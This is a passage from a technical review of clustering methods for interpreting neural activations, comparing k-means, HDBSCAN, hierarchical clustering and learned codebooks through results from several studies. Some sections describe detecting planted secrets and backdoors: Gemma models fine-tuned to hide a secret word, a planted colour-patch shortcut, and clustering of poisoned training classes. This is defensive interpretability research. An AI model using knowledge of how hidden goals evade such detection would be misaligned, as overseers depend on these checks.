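PNMI does not penalise k-means for dividing one phone among several clusters. If all the "s" frames fall into two equal clusters that contain nothing else, the score for those frames is perfect. The paper therefore also reports phone purity and cluster purity. Phone purity is the accuracy when every cluster is labelled with its most common phone. Cluster purity is the average share of a phone's frames that fall in the cluster containing the most of them. In the "s" example, phone purity is 100% and cluster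 purity is 50%. For MFCCs, going from 100 to 500 clusters raised phone purity from 33.5% to 35.6% and cut cluster purity from 9.9% to 3.1%.

K-means also ignores the order of frames, although neighbouring frames often belong to the same phone. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) replaced k-means with a hidden Markov model, which takes the sequence into account, and phone purity on HuBERT's activations rose by four percentage points. Some of the errors in k-means labels therefore come from treating each vector separately, and the same problem could arise when clustering the activations of text tokens.

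### Words of very unequal frequency

Phones are fairly common, but most words are rare, and a few words make up much of ordinary speech. This uneven distribution of words, known as Zipf's law, suits k-means badly. According to the merging formula from the worked example, merging two words that occur once each and are 1 apart adds 0.5 to the squared error. Splitting a word that occurs 1,000 times into halves whose means are δ apart reduces the error by 250δ², which is more than 0.5 once δ exceeds 0.045. Two speakers' accents could easily produce a difference that large, so k-means can lower its total error by splitting the common word and merging the two rare ones.

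Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) measured the effect in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*. They took 4.5 hours of English speech from 40 speakers, cut it at the true word boundaries and recorded activations from layer 21 of WavLM Large, another speech model. They reduced each frame to 350 dimensions with PCA, averaged the frames within each spoken word, subtracted the overall mean and rescaled the result to length one. They set the target number of clusters for every method to 8,372, the true number of distinct words.

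Of the five methods, k-means, BIRCH (which first collects vectors into small compact groups) and a Gaussian mixture describe clusters by their centres. The other two build clusters from similarities between pairs of vectors. Agglomerative clustering with average linkage repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. Graph clustering links vectors whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.3, then looks for closely connected communities.

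| Method | Similarity within clusters (NES) | Words kept together (iNES) | Combined (F1) | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 87.9 | 26.1 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| BIRCH | 88.1 | 33.7 | 48.7 | 41.8 |
| Gaussian mixture | 88.7 | 31.9 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| Agglomerative | 91.3 | 52.7 | 66.8 | 38.5 |
| Graph | 90.4 | 54.2 | 67.9 | 38.2 |

NES measures how similar the phone sequences in a cluster are, based on how many phones must be changed to turn one sequence into another. iNES measures how consistently the occurrences of one word fall in the same cluster. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column gives the smallest average number of bits needed to encode the cluster labels for a second of speech, where lower is better.

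K-means clusters appear nearly as uniform as those of the best methods. K-means gets a low combined score almost entirely because it splits common words over many clusters. A researcher who read only the members of each cluster would probably miss this, because each cluster of occurrences of "the" would look good on its own.

The result held in two languages that WavLM was not trained on. For Afrikaans words, the combined scores were 23.7 for k-means, 37.8 for agglomerative and 36.1 for graph clustering. For French they were 17.2, 33.1 and 30.8. Slabbert and colleagues chose the graph threshold in English experiments, which may have helped graph clustering in English, but they used the same threshold for Afrikaans and French.

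When automatic syllable boundaries replaced the true word boundaries, the English scores fell to 19.7, 35.1 and 37.0. In that test, the agglomerative and graph methods kept syllables together better but produced less uniform clusters, with NES scores of 64.9 and 62.5 compared with 68.3 for k-means. Both methods are also slow and scale poorly to larger datasets. On the English words, graph clustering took about three minutes and agglomerative clustering nine.

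The agglomerative result does not extend to Ward's criterion, which minimises the same squared error as k-means. Slabbert and colleagues did not test HDBSCAN, which also works from pairwise distances and has no preference for clusters of similar size. However, with a minimum cluster size of two or more, HDBSCAN cannot form a separate cluster for a word that occurs only once. Written text has similarly skewed word frequencies, so k-means on a language model's token activations probably uses many of its centroids for common tokens.

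### Secret words in Gemma

Researchers can also plant a piece of knowledge in a model and test whether a method recovers it. The Taboo testbed contains 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each fine-tuned to give clues about a secret word without using it. Rumbelow tested whether Exemplar Partitioning could reveal the words.

For each version, Rumbelow took 500 transcripts of the guessing game and recorded layer-32 activations at the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. These tokens never contained the secret. She ran the base model on the same transcripts and looked for regions with activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the base model. To interpret such a region, she ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the region's mean.

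In 17 of the 21 versions, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one new region, and in 12 it ranked first. For "book" and "song", related words such as "novels" and "musicians" ranked highly instead, bringing the number of versions with a readable new region to 19. No readable region appeared for "rock" or "salt", even at six other layers.

The 17 exact matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. The partitions had between 42 and 121 regions, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Even if all 121 regions had been candidates and their tokens had been ranked at random, a given word would have appeared in a top-four list only about 0.2% of the time. The two related-word cases are weaker evidence because Rumbelow judged them by inspection.

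Rumbelow found the matching regions by looking for the secret in the whole list of candidates, so a person who did not know the secret would have more trouble. When she considered only the two regions with the largest surplus of fine-tuned activations, 13 of the 21 versions had a match. She also gave the top tokens of the highest-ranked region to a model that was trying to guess the word. The tokens helped it guess "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made it worse at guessing "chair" and "flag". The region selected for "chair" read as "Sure" and "OK".

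The results depended heavily on the layer. The secret word "gold" ranked first at layers 32 and 36 but 89,424th at layer 40. The test also does not show whether clustering was necessary, since subtracting the base model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's might reveal many of the words too.

### A planted visual shortcut

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) planted a misleading cue that affected every decision a network made. They trained a small image classifier on cats and dogs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, adding a red patch to cats and a blue patch to dogs 90% of the time. The classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same patches but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned almost nothing about the animals beyond the patches.

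They then ran k-means separately on four layers, with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, and described each image by its sequence of cluster numbers, or path. They chose k-means because it scales to large datasets and found DBSCAN too expensive for large vision models. Three paths covered nearly all of the 10,000 images:

| Path | Images | Cats / dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 / 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
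| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 / 41 | 4,567 red, 5 other or unlisted |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 / 431 | a mix of colours |

The first two paths match patch colour even more closely than they match the animal. Almost all of the 93 images on these paths that showed the "wrong" animal must have had their path's typical patch colour, which supports the conclusion that the clusters follow the patch. When the patch colours were random, the average share of a path's images that belonged to its most common class fell from 0.96 to 0.54, as expected if the paths ignored the animals.

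Unlike Chen and colleagues, Kroeger and Bindschaedler do not compare these clusters with clusters of raw pixels, so a bright patch might be enough to separate the images without any network. They also chose three clusters for the last layer after trying several values and noticing a third group that matched neither colour rule.

### Planted groups and natural ones

Chen and colleagues suggest that the planted groups in their tests may have been unusually easy to find because training forces the network to separate them. In one experiment, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and planted examples of 4, 5 and 6 in it. K-means separated planted from genuine examples with 99.9% accuracy, but the genuine 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. The task required the network to distinguish 4s from 7s, but not 7s from 8s. The patterns that interpretability researchers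 hope to discover may be more like the difference between 7 and 8.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies triggers that fool networks nobody has tampered with, so the networks were never trained to treat the trigger as a separate case. When the researchers applied Activation Clustering to sets of images with and without these triggers, the silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images.

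In several of these tests, the researchers also knew how many groups to expect. Chen and colleagues knew that a poisoned class should contain two, and Slabbert and colleagues gave each algorithm the true number of words. A researcher exploring ordinary activations has to choose these numbers without knowing the correct ones.

Scoring clusters against known labels can also penalize a meaningful cluster. If k-means divides the vowel in "see" by speaker, cluster purity falls even though speaker is a real property of the recording. In Chen's experiments, k-means divided each clean class in two. The halves might have reflected different styles of handwriting or nothing at all, but the only labels available were "planted" and "genuine", which couldn't be used to tell which was true.

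## Comparisons of clustering methods on the same activations

Direct comparisons of k-means and HDBSCAN on neural activations appear to be rare. In the clearest example, Bağcı and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with k-means in DUNE, their method for separating the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares k-means with hierarchical clustering and a learned codebook on four language models, but not with HDBSCAN. In both studies, the methods differ in more than the algorithm. They may also form different numbers of clusters, start from differently prepared vectors or treat poorly fitting vectors differently, and any of these can change the scores.

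### How DUNE splits a neuron

DUNE replaces a neuron with several subunits that add up to it, so a researcher can measure or switch off each one. Like PURE, a method that Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, it assumes that the different concepts a neuron responds to, such as dogs and violins, reach it through different units in the previous layer. PURE clusters these pathways with k-means but leaves the network unchanged, so its clusters only describe the neuron's inputs.

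The main test used the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, an image model trained without labels. For each of the layer's 768 neurons, Bağcı and colleagues collected the 400,000 image patches that activated it most strongly. Each patch yields a contribution vector with 3,072 entries, one for each unit in the previous layer. They clustered these vectors with HDBSCAN because k-means requires the number of clusters in advance.

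HDBSCAN ran on the contribution vectors in all 3,072 dimensions, far more than the 50 to 100 that its documentation suggests it can handle well. With a minimum cluster size of 1,000 and the default `min_samples`, each core distance was the distance to about the thousandth neighbour, which smooths out much of the random variation between individual vectors. The vectors may also vary along far fewer than 3,072 directions.

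Instead of setting noise points aside, DUNE assigns each vector c to the cluster for which it has the highest membership probability p(c), then uses that probability as a weight when it averages the cluster:

r = Σ p(c) · c

It rescales r to length one. A vector with a probability near zero therefore barely affects the average, whichever cluster it joins.

These averages determine how DUNE divides the neuron's incoming weights. If a unit in the previous layer matters clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit receives the whole weight. If it matters clearly more to several clusters, their subunits share the weight, and if no cluster stands out, all the subunits get equal parts. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 3 and 4 from units A, B and C. Unit A matters mainly to the dog cluster, B mainly to the violin cluster, and C equally to both. The dog subunit then gets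 the weights 2, 0 and 2, and the violin subunit gets 0, 3 and 2. A picture that activates only A and C, each at strength 1, gives the neuron a value of 6, with 4 coming from the dog subunit and 2 from the violin subunit.

The subunits always add up to the neuron's original value, so even a bad clustering leaves the network's output unchanged. Every input also gets a value from every subunit, including inputs that HDBSCAN would label as noise. This makes DUNE easier to compare with k-means, because the result doesn't depend on whether the scores count noise points. But for the same reason, the comparison can't show whether leaving vectors out is useful.

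### K-means in place of HDBSCAN

Bağcı and colleagues tested both algorithms on contribution vectors and on the layer's own activations. In the tests on activations, they used each cluster's centroid as a direction and computed a unit's value as the dot product of the activation with that direction. As a control, they split each neuron's weights at random.

| Vectors clustered | Algorithm | Judges' rank | C-Score | SIM@1 |
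|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 1 | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Contributions | k-means | 2 | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Activations | HDBSCAN | 3 | 80.1 | 25.7 |
| Activations | k-means | 5 | 78.6 | 27.3 |
| None | random split | 4 | 35.7 | 13.4 |

The judges' rank comes from three models that process images and text. They received pairs of image sets, each containing the nine images that most strongly activated a unit, and chose the more coherent set from each pair. C-Score is the average cosine similarity, as a percentage, between the layer's activations for the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit, with more weight on the strongest. SIM@1 is the correlation between a unit's actual activations on new images and those predicted from one concept chosen to explain the unit. It therefore also covers images that activate the unit weakly.

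With contribution vectors, both algorithms do far better than a random split. HDBSCAN leads by 12 points on C-Score, while k-means leads by 1.5 points on SIM@1. The SIM@1 gap is small given standard deviations of 0.9 for HDBSCAN and 0.4 for k-means across three samples of the data. With activations, HDBSCAN again leads on C-Score, by 1.5 points, and k-means again leads on SIM@1, by 1.6 points.

Changing what the algorithms cluster affects SIM@1 much more. With either algorithm, clustering activations instead of contributions lowers it by about eight points. C-Score rises, but it measures similarity in the same space where these clusters were formed, so tight clusters score well almost by definition. The judges ranked k-means on activations below the random split, despite its C-Score of 78.6.

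HDBSCAN may do better on C-Score because its cluster averages depend mostly on vectors in dense regions, which could make a subunit's strongest images more alike without helping to predict its weaker responses. A separate test of HDBSCAN's settings, with about half as many subunits, supports this. Raising `min_samples` from 1 to 500 increased C-Score from 55.1 to 61.9 but lowered SIM@1 from 35.3 to 28.9. Running UMAP first gave the lowest C-Score of any HDBSCAN version in that test, 54.2, and the highest SIM@1, 39.2. Bağcı and colleagues conclude that DUNE is robust to these choices, which is fair for C-Score, but SIM@1 ranged from 28.6 to 39.2, a spread several times the gap between k-means and HDBSCAN.

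The swap also changed how many clusters each neuron had. K-means gave every neuron eight, while HDBSCAN gave a number that varied by neuron and averaged about eight. Because the scores are averages over subunits, neurons with many clusters count for more under HDBSCAN. Suppose one neuron's subunits all have a C-Score of 40 and another's all have 70. With eight subunits each, the average is 55. If HDBSCAN gives the first neuron one subunit and the second 15, the average is 68, even though neither neuron's subunits are more coherent. This example is extreme, but the gap is as large as the one in the table. Running k-means with the number of clusters that HDBSCAN found for each neuron would remove this difference. The comparison also covers only one layer of one image model, so it is weak evidence about language models.

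### Fixed and variable numbers of clusters

In *SPICE* (ICML 2026), Lee, Kwon and colleagues also object to setting the number of clusters in advance, which they call a manual heuristic that limits earlier methods. Their method chooses the number automatically for each neuron. They use it to compare how polysemantic neurons are in convolutional networks and transformers, and at different depths. With a fixed number of clusters per neuron, such as eight, the cluster count could not show that one layer was more polysemantic than another.

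This objection applies only to using the same k for every neuron. A researcher can still run k-means on each neuron with several values of k and keep the value with the best score, much as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does with hierarchical clustering. The result then depends on the score, which may favour few or many clusters.

The number of clusters HDBSCAN finds also depends partly on the researcher's choices. To compare DUNE with SAEs that had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons, Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the minimum cluster size or the number of patches until HDBSCAN found a similar number of clusters. With 60,000 patches per neuron, HDBSCAN found about four clusters per neuron on average and did not split 95 of the 768 neurons. With 400,000 patches, it found about eight per neuron.

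Much of that increase could arise because a larger sample contains more patches of each meaning. With a minimum cluster size of 1,000, a meaning that accounts for 0.5% of patches is too rare to form a cluster in a sample of 60,000, where it has 300 patches, but can form one in a sample of 400,000, where it has 2,000. The larger sample also includes weaker activations, which may add new meanings. In either case, the researcher has considerable control over the total number of clusters, and HDBSCAN determines how they are distributed among neurons.

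### A learned codebook as a form of k-means

Yu and colleagues proposed Vector Quantized Latent Concepts, or VQLC, as an alternative to both k-means and hierarchical clustering. An encoder, which is a small neural network, transforms each activation vector h into a vector z. VQLC then replaces z with e, the nearest of 400 stored vectors, which together form the codebook. A decoder tries to rebuild h from e alone. Training minimises

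‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The second term keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook. Each stored vector moves towards the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, with recent batches counting most.

VQLC is close to mini-batch k-means. The main difference is that VQLC learns how to prepare the vectors while it forms the clusters, whereas a researcher using k-means must choose the preparation beforehand. VQLC also spreads its initial stored vectors far apart and replaces any that go unused for long. If it outperforms k-means, any of these differences could be responsible.

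The comparison used the last layer of four models. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on each task, while Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B received only a prompt. The three tasks were to identify the topic of a news article (AG News), the sentiment of a film review (ERASER) and whether a comment was toxic (Jigsaw). This gives 12 combinations of model and task. The hierarchical method was LACOAT, an earlier system that uses agglomerative clustering.

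Yu and colleagues dropped tokens that occurred fewer than five times and kept 20 random occurrences of each of the others, apart from special classification tokens. This removes much of the imbalance in word frequency that leads k-means to split common words, so k-means may perform better here than it would on ordinary text.

The methods also assign new vectors differently. VQLC picks the nearest stored vector after encoding, k-means picks the centroid with the highest cosine similarity, and LACOAT trains a separate classifier to predict the cluster. A poor result on test data could therefore come from the assignment rule even if the clusters were good.

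### Running time and memory

Yu and colleagues measured cost on Qwen activations with 2,048 entries each, using between 10,000 and 500,000 tokens from the film reviews:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | about 1 minute at 10,000 tokens, 7 minutes at 500,000 | 1.8 GB at 10,000, 17.5 GB at 500,000 |
| VQLC | about 1 minute at 10,000 tokens, 9 minutes at 500,000 | 1.9 GB at 10,000, 2.5 GB at 500,000 |
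| Hierarchical (LACOAT) | about 3.5 hours at 100,000 tokens | 229 GB at 200,000, then failure at larger sizes |

The memory figures for k-means and VQLC measure GPU memory, while those for LACOAT measure main memory, but this difference cannot explain such a large gap. Storing each pairwise similarity once, at eight bytes, takes 160 GB for 200,000 vectors and 1 TB for 500,000.

VQLC's memory advantage over k-means probably has little to do with its learned encoder. Yu and colleagues attribute its nearly constant memory use to small batches and a fixed-size codebook. Mini-batch k-means has both, so its memory use should also stay nearly constant. The 500,000 vectors take up only 4.1 GB at four bytes per number, so much of the 17.5 GB that k-means uses must come from how the software handles them.

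DUNE reports that a full run with HDBSCAN on the DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or a little over two minutes per neuron. This can't be compared directly with the seven minutes for k-means, because it includes collecting the activations and dividing the weights. Bağcı and colleagues describe their implementation as unoptimised and say that a smaller minimum cluster size would shorten the run substantially.

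### Removing a concept direction

To test whether a cluster captures something the model uses, Yu and colleagues took the vector from which the model makes its decision, found its cluster and removed the cluster's direction v:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

They then measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. A larger change counts as a better result. Averaged over the three tasks, the changes were:

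| Model | K-means | Hierarchical | VQLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.498 | 0.577 | 0.574 |
| RoBERTa | 0.567 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.151 |

VQLC has the highest overall average, 0.339, compared with 0.333 for hierarchical clustering and 0.308 for k-means. About two-thirds of its lead over k-means comes from one case, AG News with BERT, where k-means scored 0.504 and the other two methods scored about 0.75. Without that case, the averages are 0.302 for VQLC, 0.295 for hierarchical clustering and 0.291 for k-means. K-means got the same low score with all three random seeds, so unlucky starting points are probably not the cause.

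Hierarchical clustering did not clearly beat k-means, despite needing much more computation. Its confidence change was larger than that of k-means in six of the 12 combinations, smaller in five, and tied in one. The evidence of a difference between methods is strongest for Llama, where VQLC ranked first and k-means last on all three tasks.

A change of settings can affect scores as much as a change of method. On AG News with RoBERTa, VQLC scored about 0.73, hierarchical clustering 0.722 and k-means 0.718. VQLC's score fell to 0.720 with 200 codebook vectors instead of 400, to 0.712 with 800, to 0.717 with a simpler, linear encoder, and to 0.713 when the codebook started from random values. Any one of these changes would have put it behind hierarchical clustering. On AG News with Qwen, starting from random values raised VQLC's score from 0.195 to 0.226, moving it from behind k-means (0.203)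 to ahead of it.

The test also favours some clusters for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Removing v removes a fraction cos²θ of h's squared length, where θ is the angle between h and v. If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its cluster's centroid, it loses 81% of its squared length, so a large effect on the output is unsurprising. When a method's centroids lie closer in angle to their members, the test removes more of each vector, and the method may score higher for that reason alone.

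The common offset makes the result harder to interpret, because it can give an unrelated cluster's centroid a cosine similarity near 0.9 with h, and removing that centroid's direction would then do similar damage. A useful control would be to remove the directions of randomly chosen clusters and check whether removing the assigned cluster's direction has a larger effect. The test also compares directions from different spaces, because VQLC averages the encoder's outputs to get v, whereas the hierarchical method averages the original activations.

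### Rankings by language models

Yu and colleagues also asked three language models, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, to judge the clusters as explanations. For each of 50 test examples per combination, the judges received the text, the model's prediction and the contents of the cluster each method had assigned. These contents were usually up to ten of the cluster's frequent tokens, or five sample sentences if special tokens dominated the cluster. The judges ranked the three explanations from 1 (best) to 3, and the researchers kept only ranks on which at least two judges agreed.

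VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 combinations, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. Hierarchical clustering's advantage over k-means was clearer in the judges' rankings than in the removal test. The judges ranked it above k-means in seven of the nine combinations with RoBERTa, Llama and Qwen.

The two tests sometimes gave opposite results for the same clusters. On toxic comments with RoBERTa, k-means had the largest confidence change but the worst average rank, 2.25. On AG News with Llama, it had by far the best rank, 1.19, but the smallest confidence change. The judges also agreed least in the second case, where Kendall's W was 0.30, compared with at least 0.6 everywhere else (1 means full agreement and 0 means none). Neither test can replace the other, because a cluster can share a topic with the input even if its direction has little effect on the model's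 answer.

The judges were instructed to prefer clusters that matched the specific topic or event in the text, which favours narrow clusters and may also have influenced the rankings. In one news example about rising oil prices and a slowing economy, VQLC's cluster contained oil prices, GDP figures and treasury markets. The k-means cluster mixed oil prices with general stock-market news, and the hierarchical cluster contained indicators such as jobless claims and factory output. All three are recognisably about economics, and whether the narrowest is best depends on what the researcher wants to learn. The prompt template also has a field for each method's name, which could have biased the judges if it contained the real names.

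## Choosing settings and checking stability

Changing the settings can alter a clustering as much as changing the algorithm, so researchers need a way to choose settings that doesn't depend on whether the clusters look appealing. They also need to know whether another run or another sample would produce the same clusters, and whether data without clusters would give a similar result.

### Choosing k

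The lowest possible k-means error φ falls as k rises, reaching zero when every distinct vector has its own centroid, so φ alone is not enough to choose k. The elbow method is to plot φ against k and choose the value of k after which the error falls slowly.

The silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), also takes the distance between clusters into account. With more than two clusters, b is a vector's average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score for a clustering is the average over all vectors, and a vector alone in its cluster gets 0. For the eight numbers in the worked example, the best solutions give:

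| k | φ | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 658.9 | undefined |
| 2 | 196 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.56 |

Both methods give three clusters. Choosing the number of clusters is harder for activations, because features of different weights produce structure at several scales. In the example with colour, language and grammatical role, ten clusters account for 94.4% of the variance, so the elbow is at ten. Going from ten clusters to 20 lowers the silhouette from 0.81 to 0.74. Either method would therefore give the ten colours rather than the 20 groups that also separate French from English.

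Silhouette scores also shrink in high dimensions. For the two groups of 1,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, a is about 39.2 and b is about 40.4, which gives a score of 0.03 even though k-means can separate the groups almost perfectly. After PCA to 50 dimensions, the same groups score about 0.29. Silhouette scores are therefore comparable only between clusterings of vectors prepared the same way.

The gap statistic compares φ with the error on simulated data without clusters:

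Gap(k) = average of log φ on simulated data − log φ on the real data

The usual rule for the gap statistic picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus the simulation's standard error. Unlike the elbow and silhouette methods, it can return k = 1. The standard simulation spreads points evenly over a box. Activations are not evenly spread even when they have no clusters, so normally distributed data with the same covariance as the activations make a stricter comparison.

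Held-out error, the average squared distance from new vectors to their nearest centroid, can reveal when centroids fit chance variation. Suppose we divide 10,000 vectors of 768-dimensional standard normal data into 1,000 clusters of ten. A single centroid would give an error of about 768 on both these vectors and new ones. With 1,000 centroids, the error falls to 691 or less on the original vectors but rises to about 787 on new ones. On real activations, held-out error may keep falling over a wide range of k because smaller clusters follow continuous variation more closely. In that case, a low held-out error shows that the centroids summarise the data well, but it doesn't show that the data contain k separate groups.

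When no k stands out, a researcher can examine a hierarchy of clusters at several levels. Ward's method builds this hierarchy directly. Alternatively, the researcher can run k-means with k = 10, 30, 100 and 300 and check which small clusters fall almost entirely inside one larger cluster. Rumbelow does something similar with Exemplar Partitioning, building dictionaries at several distance thresholds and comparing the results.

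### Choosing HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size

The minimum cluster size should be based on the rarest pattern the study needs to find. If that pattern occurs in 0.5% of 20,000 vectors, it has about 100 members. With a minimum of 50, HDBSCAN can still find the pattern if it labels some of those members as noise, but a minimum of 200 is too large for the pattern to form its own cluster. A very small minimum lets chance fluctuations in density count as clusters.

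Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, tested this setting on image transformers. To save computation, they replaced a layer's MLP with several "experts", smaller subnetworks of which only one processes each token. They clustered the MLP's hidden activations with HDBSCAN and built an expert for each cluster from the neurons whose activations varied most within it. At run time, each token goes to the expert whose average input is most similar to the token's input.

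They expressed the minimum cluster size as a share of the sample, so that the setting would apply to samples of other sizes, and tried values from 0.05% to 1.5%. With the 126,080 tokens per layer that they normally used, this meant 63 to 1,891 tokens. Larger minimums gave fewer, larger experts, which preserved accuracy better but saved less computation. They chose 0.6%, or about 756 tokens, because raising the minimum further improved accuracy little after one round of fine-tuning. In the search on the DeiT-S model, this value gave 77.2% accuracy with 31% less computation, compared with 79.7% accuracy for the original network.

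This is a sensible way to choose a setting when the clusters have a practical use. It doesn't show that 0.6% is the natural size of a pattern, and a researcher looking for rare patterns might need a much smaller value.

Berisha and colleagues also included a control missing from DUNE's comparison, basing the number of k-means clusters in each layer on the number HDBSCAN found. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 67.6% with HDBSCAN and 47.3% with k-means. After fine-tuning, it was 78.1% with HDBSCAN and 76.7% with k-means, and HDBSCAN also reduced computation more (31% compared with 23%). The number of clusters therefore cannot explain HDBSCAN's advantage here. Leaving out noise points might explain it, since averages over dense regions could be better for routing tokens. The paper does not report how many tokens HDBSCAN left out, and image classification accuracy does not measure whether people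 can interpret the clusters.

### Choosing min_samples and epsilon

By default, HDBSCAN sets `min_samples` equal to the minimum cluster size. When that size is in the hundreds, the default can label many points as noise, so it makes sense to set the two separately. A researcher could keep the minimum cluster size at 50 and try `min_samples` values of 5, 15 and 50. If a cluster appears only at 5, a few unusually close neighbours may have created it. If it disappears only at 50, it may be too small for that much smoothing.

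Epsilon is best left at zero until HDBSCAN returns many small clusters that seem to share one description. Its value depends on the distance measure, so a setting from one study can't be copied to another with different vectors.

The colour feature in *Circuit Insights* shows how sensitive the result can be to the settings. The paper's method, CircuitLens, represents each input by the set of earlier features and attention heads that helped activate the feature under study. It compares two inputs by their Jaccard similarity, the number of these contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either set. If two inputs have ten contributors each and share four, their similarity is 4/16 = 0.25. Their distance, taken as one minus similarity, is 0.75, so an epsilon of 0.8 would link them directly but an epsilon of 0.7 would not.

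With epsilon at 0.7 and `min_samples` at 3, the inputs split into white clothing, green or black containers, and outliers, as described earlier. At 0.8 they formed one cluster, which is a better fit because all the inputs, including the former outliers, share earlier features for colours and materials. Raising epsilon joins groups in both HDBSCAN, the algorithm named in the paper's appendix, and DBSCAN, the one named in its method section.

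The choice of 0.7 also matters for the paper's wider results, because CircuitLens used it for other features. It found an average of 4.5 clusters per feature in layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B and 1.05 in layer 0. The paper takes the higher number as a sign that features in layer 7 respond to several unrelated things. But some of those features may be like the colour feature, which has one meaning that the setting splits into several clusters. Repeating the count at 0.8 would show how much of the difference between layers remains.

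### Density-based clustering validation

Silhouette favours k-means because it rewards compact, round clusters and uses average distances. In a long, curved cluster, a vector at one end can be closer on average to a neighbouring cluster than to its own. Density-based clustering validation (DBCV) instead uses the links between neighbouring points. For cluster C, its score is

V(C) = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness)

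Sparseness is the longest link in a cluster's minimum spanning tree, and separation is the shortest link from that cluster to another. Both use a form of mutual reachability distance, and the full definition excludes points at the tree's ends. The overall score weights each cluster by its share of all points, with noise points counted in the total, and ranges from −1 to 1.

We can do a simplified calculation with the core distances from the worked example. HDBSCAN's two groups each have a longest internal link of 2 and are 8 apart, so each scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. They contain seven of the eight points, so the total is 7/8 × 0.75 ≈ 0.66. If k-means with k = 4 splits the second group into {10, 11} and {12, 13}, each half has an internal link of 2 but is only 1 away from the other half, so it scores −0.5.

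DBCV favours HDBSCAN because it scores clusters on almost the same property that HDBSCAN uses to find them. The silhouette can also favour HDBSCAN if the calculation leaves out noise points. For example, dropping the point at 30 raises the average for the three-cluster solution from 0.75 to 0.85 without improving either group. Neither score can show which algorithm is better, but each can help compare settings of the same algorithm.

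High dimensions also make DBCV less reliable. Its version of core distance averages over all the other members of a cluster, but raises inverse distances to the power d before averaging. With d = 768 and 1,000 members, the result is always within 1% of the distance to the nearest neighbour. The score then depends on a few links, and even a correct division of the two groups in 768 dimensions would probably score below zero. The hdbscan library has a faster approximation, `relative_validity_`, intended only for comparing settings.

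### Counting the noise

Suppose HDBSCAN labels 9,000 of 10,000 vectors as noise and puts 950 of the remaining 1,000 in the correct groups. Purity among the clustered vectors is 95%, but HDBSCAN has correctly grouped only 9.5% of the data. A study that reports only purity omits the fact that 90% of the vectors were left unclustered. For a fair comparison, a researcher could score k-means on only the 1,000 vectors closest to their centroids, relative to each cluster's spread.

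Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, used HDBSCAN to group images that produced similar activity across a whole layer. In a convolutional layer, each channel computes one value for every position in an image. To keep an animal's position from affecting the grouping, they averaged each channel's values before clustering. They ruled out k-means because it needs the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer contains. For HDBSCAN, they kept the default minimum cluster size of five and used leaf selection to get small, uniform clusters. One cluster in a late layer of an image classifier contained images of people holding fish. Most training images of the tench, a fish, also show people holding it, so the network may have learned the setting instead of the fish.

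For the larger networks, they used about 12,000 images, so a minimum of five is roughly 0.04% of the sample, about a fifteenth of the share in the expert study. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, reran the method with the recommended settings. On an image classifier, 73–95% of images belonged to no cluster. On a network that decodes radio signals, 59–97% of inputs were unclustered, and the share grew with sample size. They also point out that the original study did not analyse unclustered inputs. A cluster such as the people holding fish can still be real, but the clusters together may describe only a small part of what the layer represents.

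Reducing the number of points labelled as noise doesn't necessarily improve the clustering. When Tuononen and colleagues switched from leaf selection to the standard stability rule and adjusted the minimum cluster size, most of the noise points in the radio network disappeared, but nearly all the inputs fell into one large cluster. DBCV and cluster persistence, a measure of how long clusters last as the density threshold changes, were both close to zero. A two-dimensional UMAP plot showed a continuous path that followed the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's strength relative to background noise. Conventional receivers also adjust gradually to this ratio, so the network plausibly learned a continuum, and any division of a continuum into clusters would be arbitrary.

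Without averaging or other summarising of each channel, HDBSCAN labelled every input as noise. Adding UMAP sometimes put every input in a cluster, but the results varied erratically between layers and settings. A search that stops at the first setting with little noise could therefore choose one that worked only by chance.

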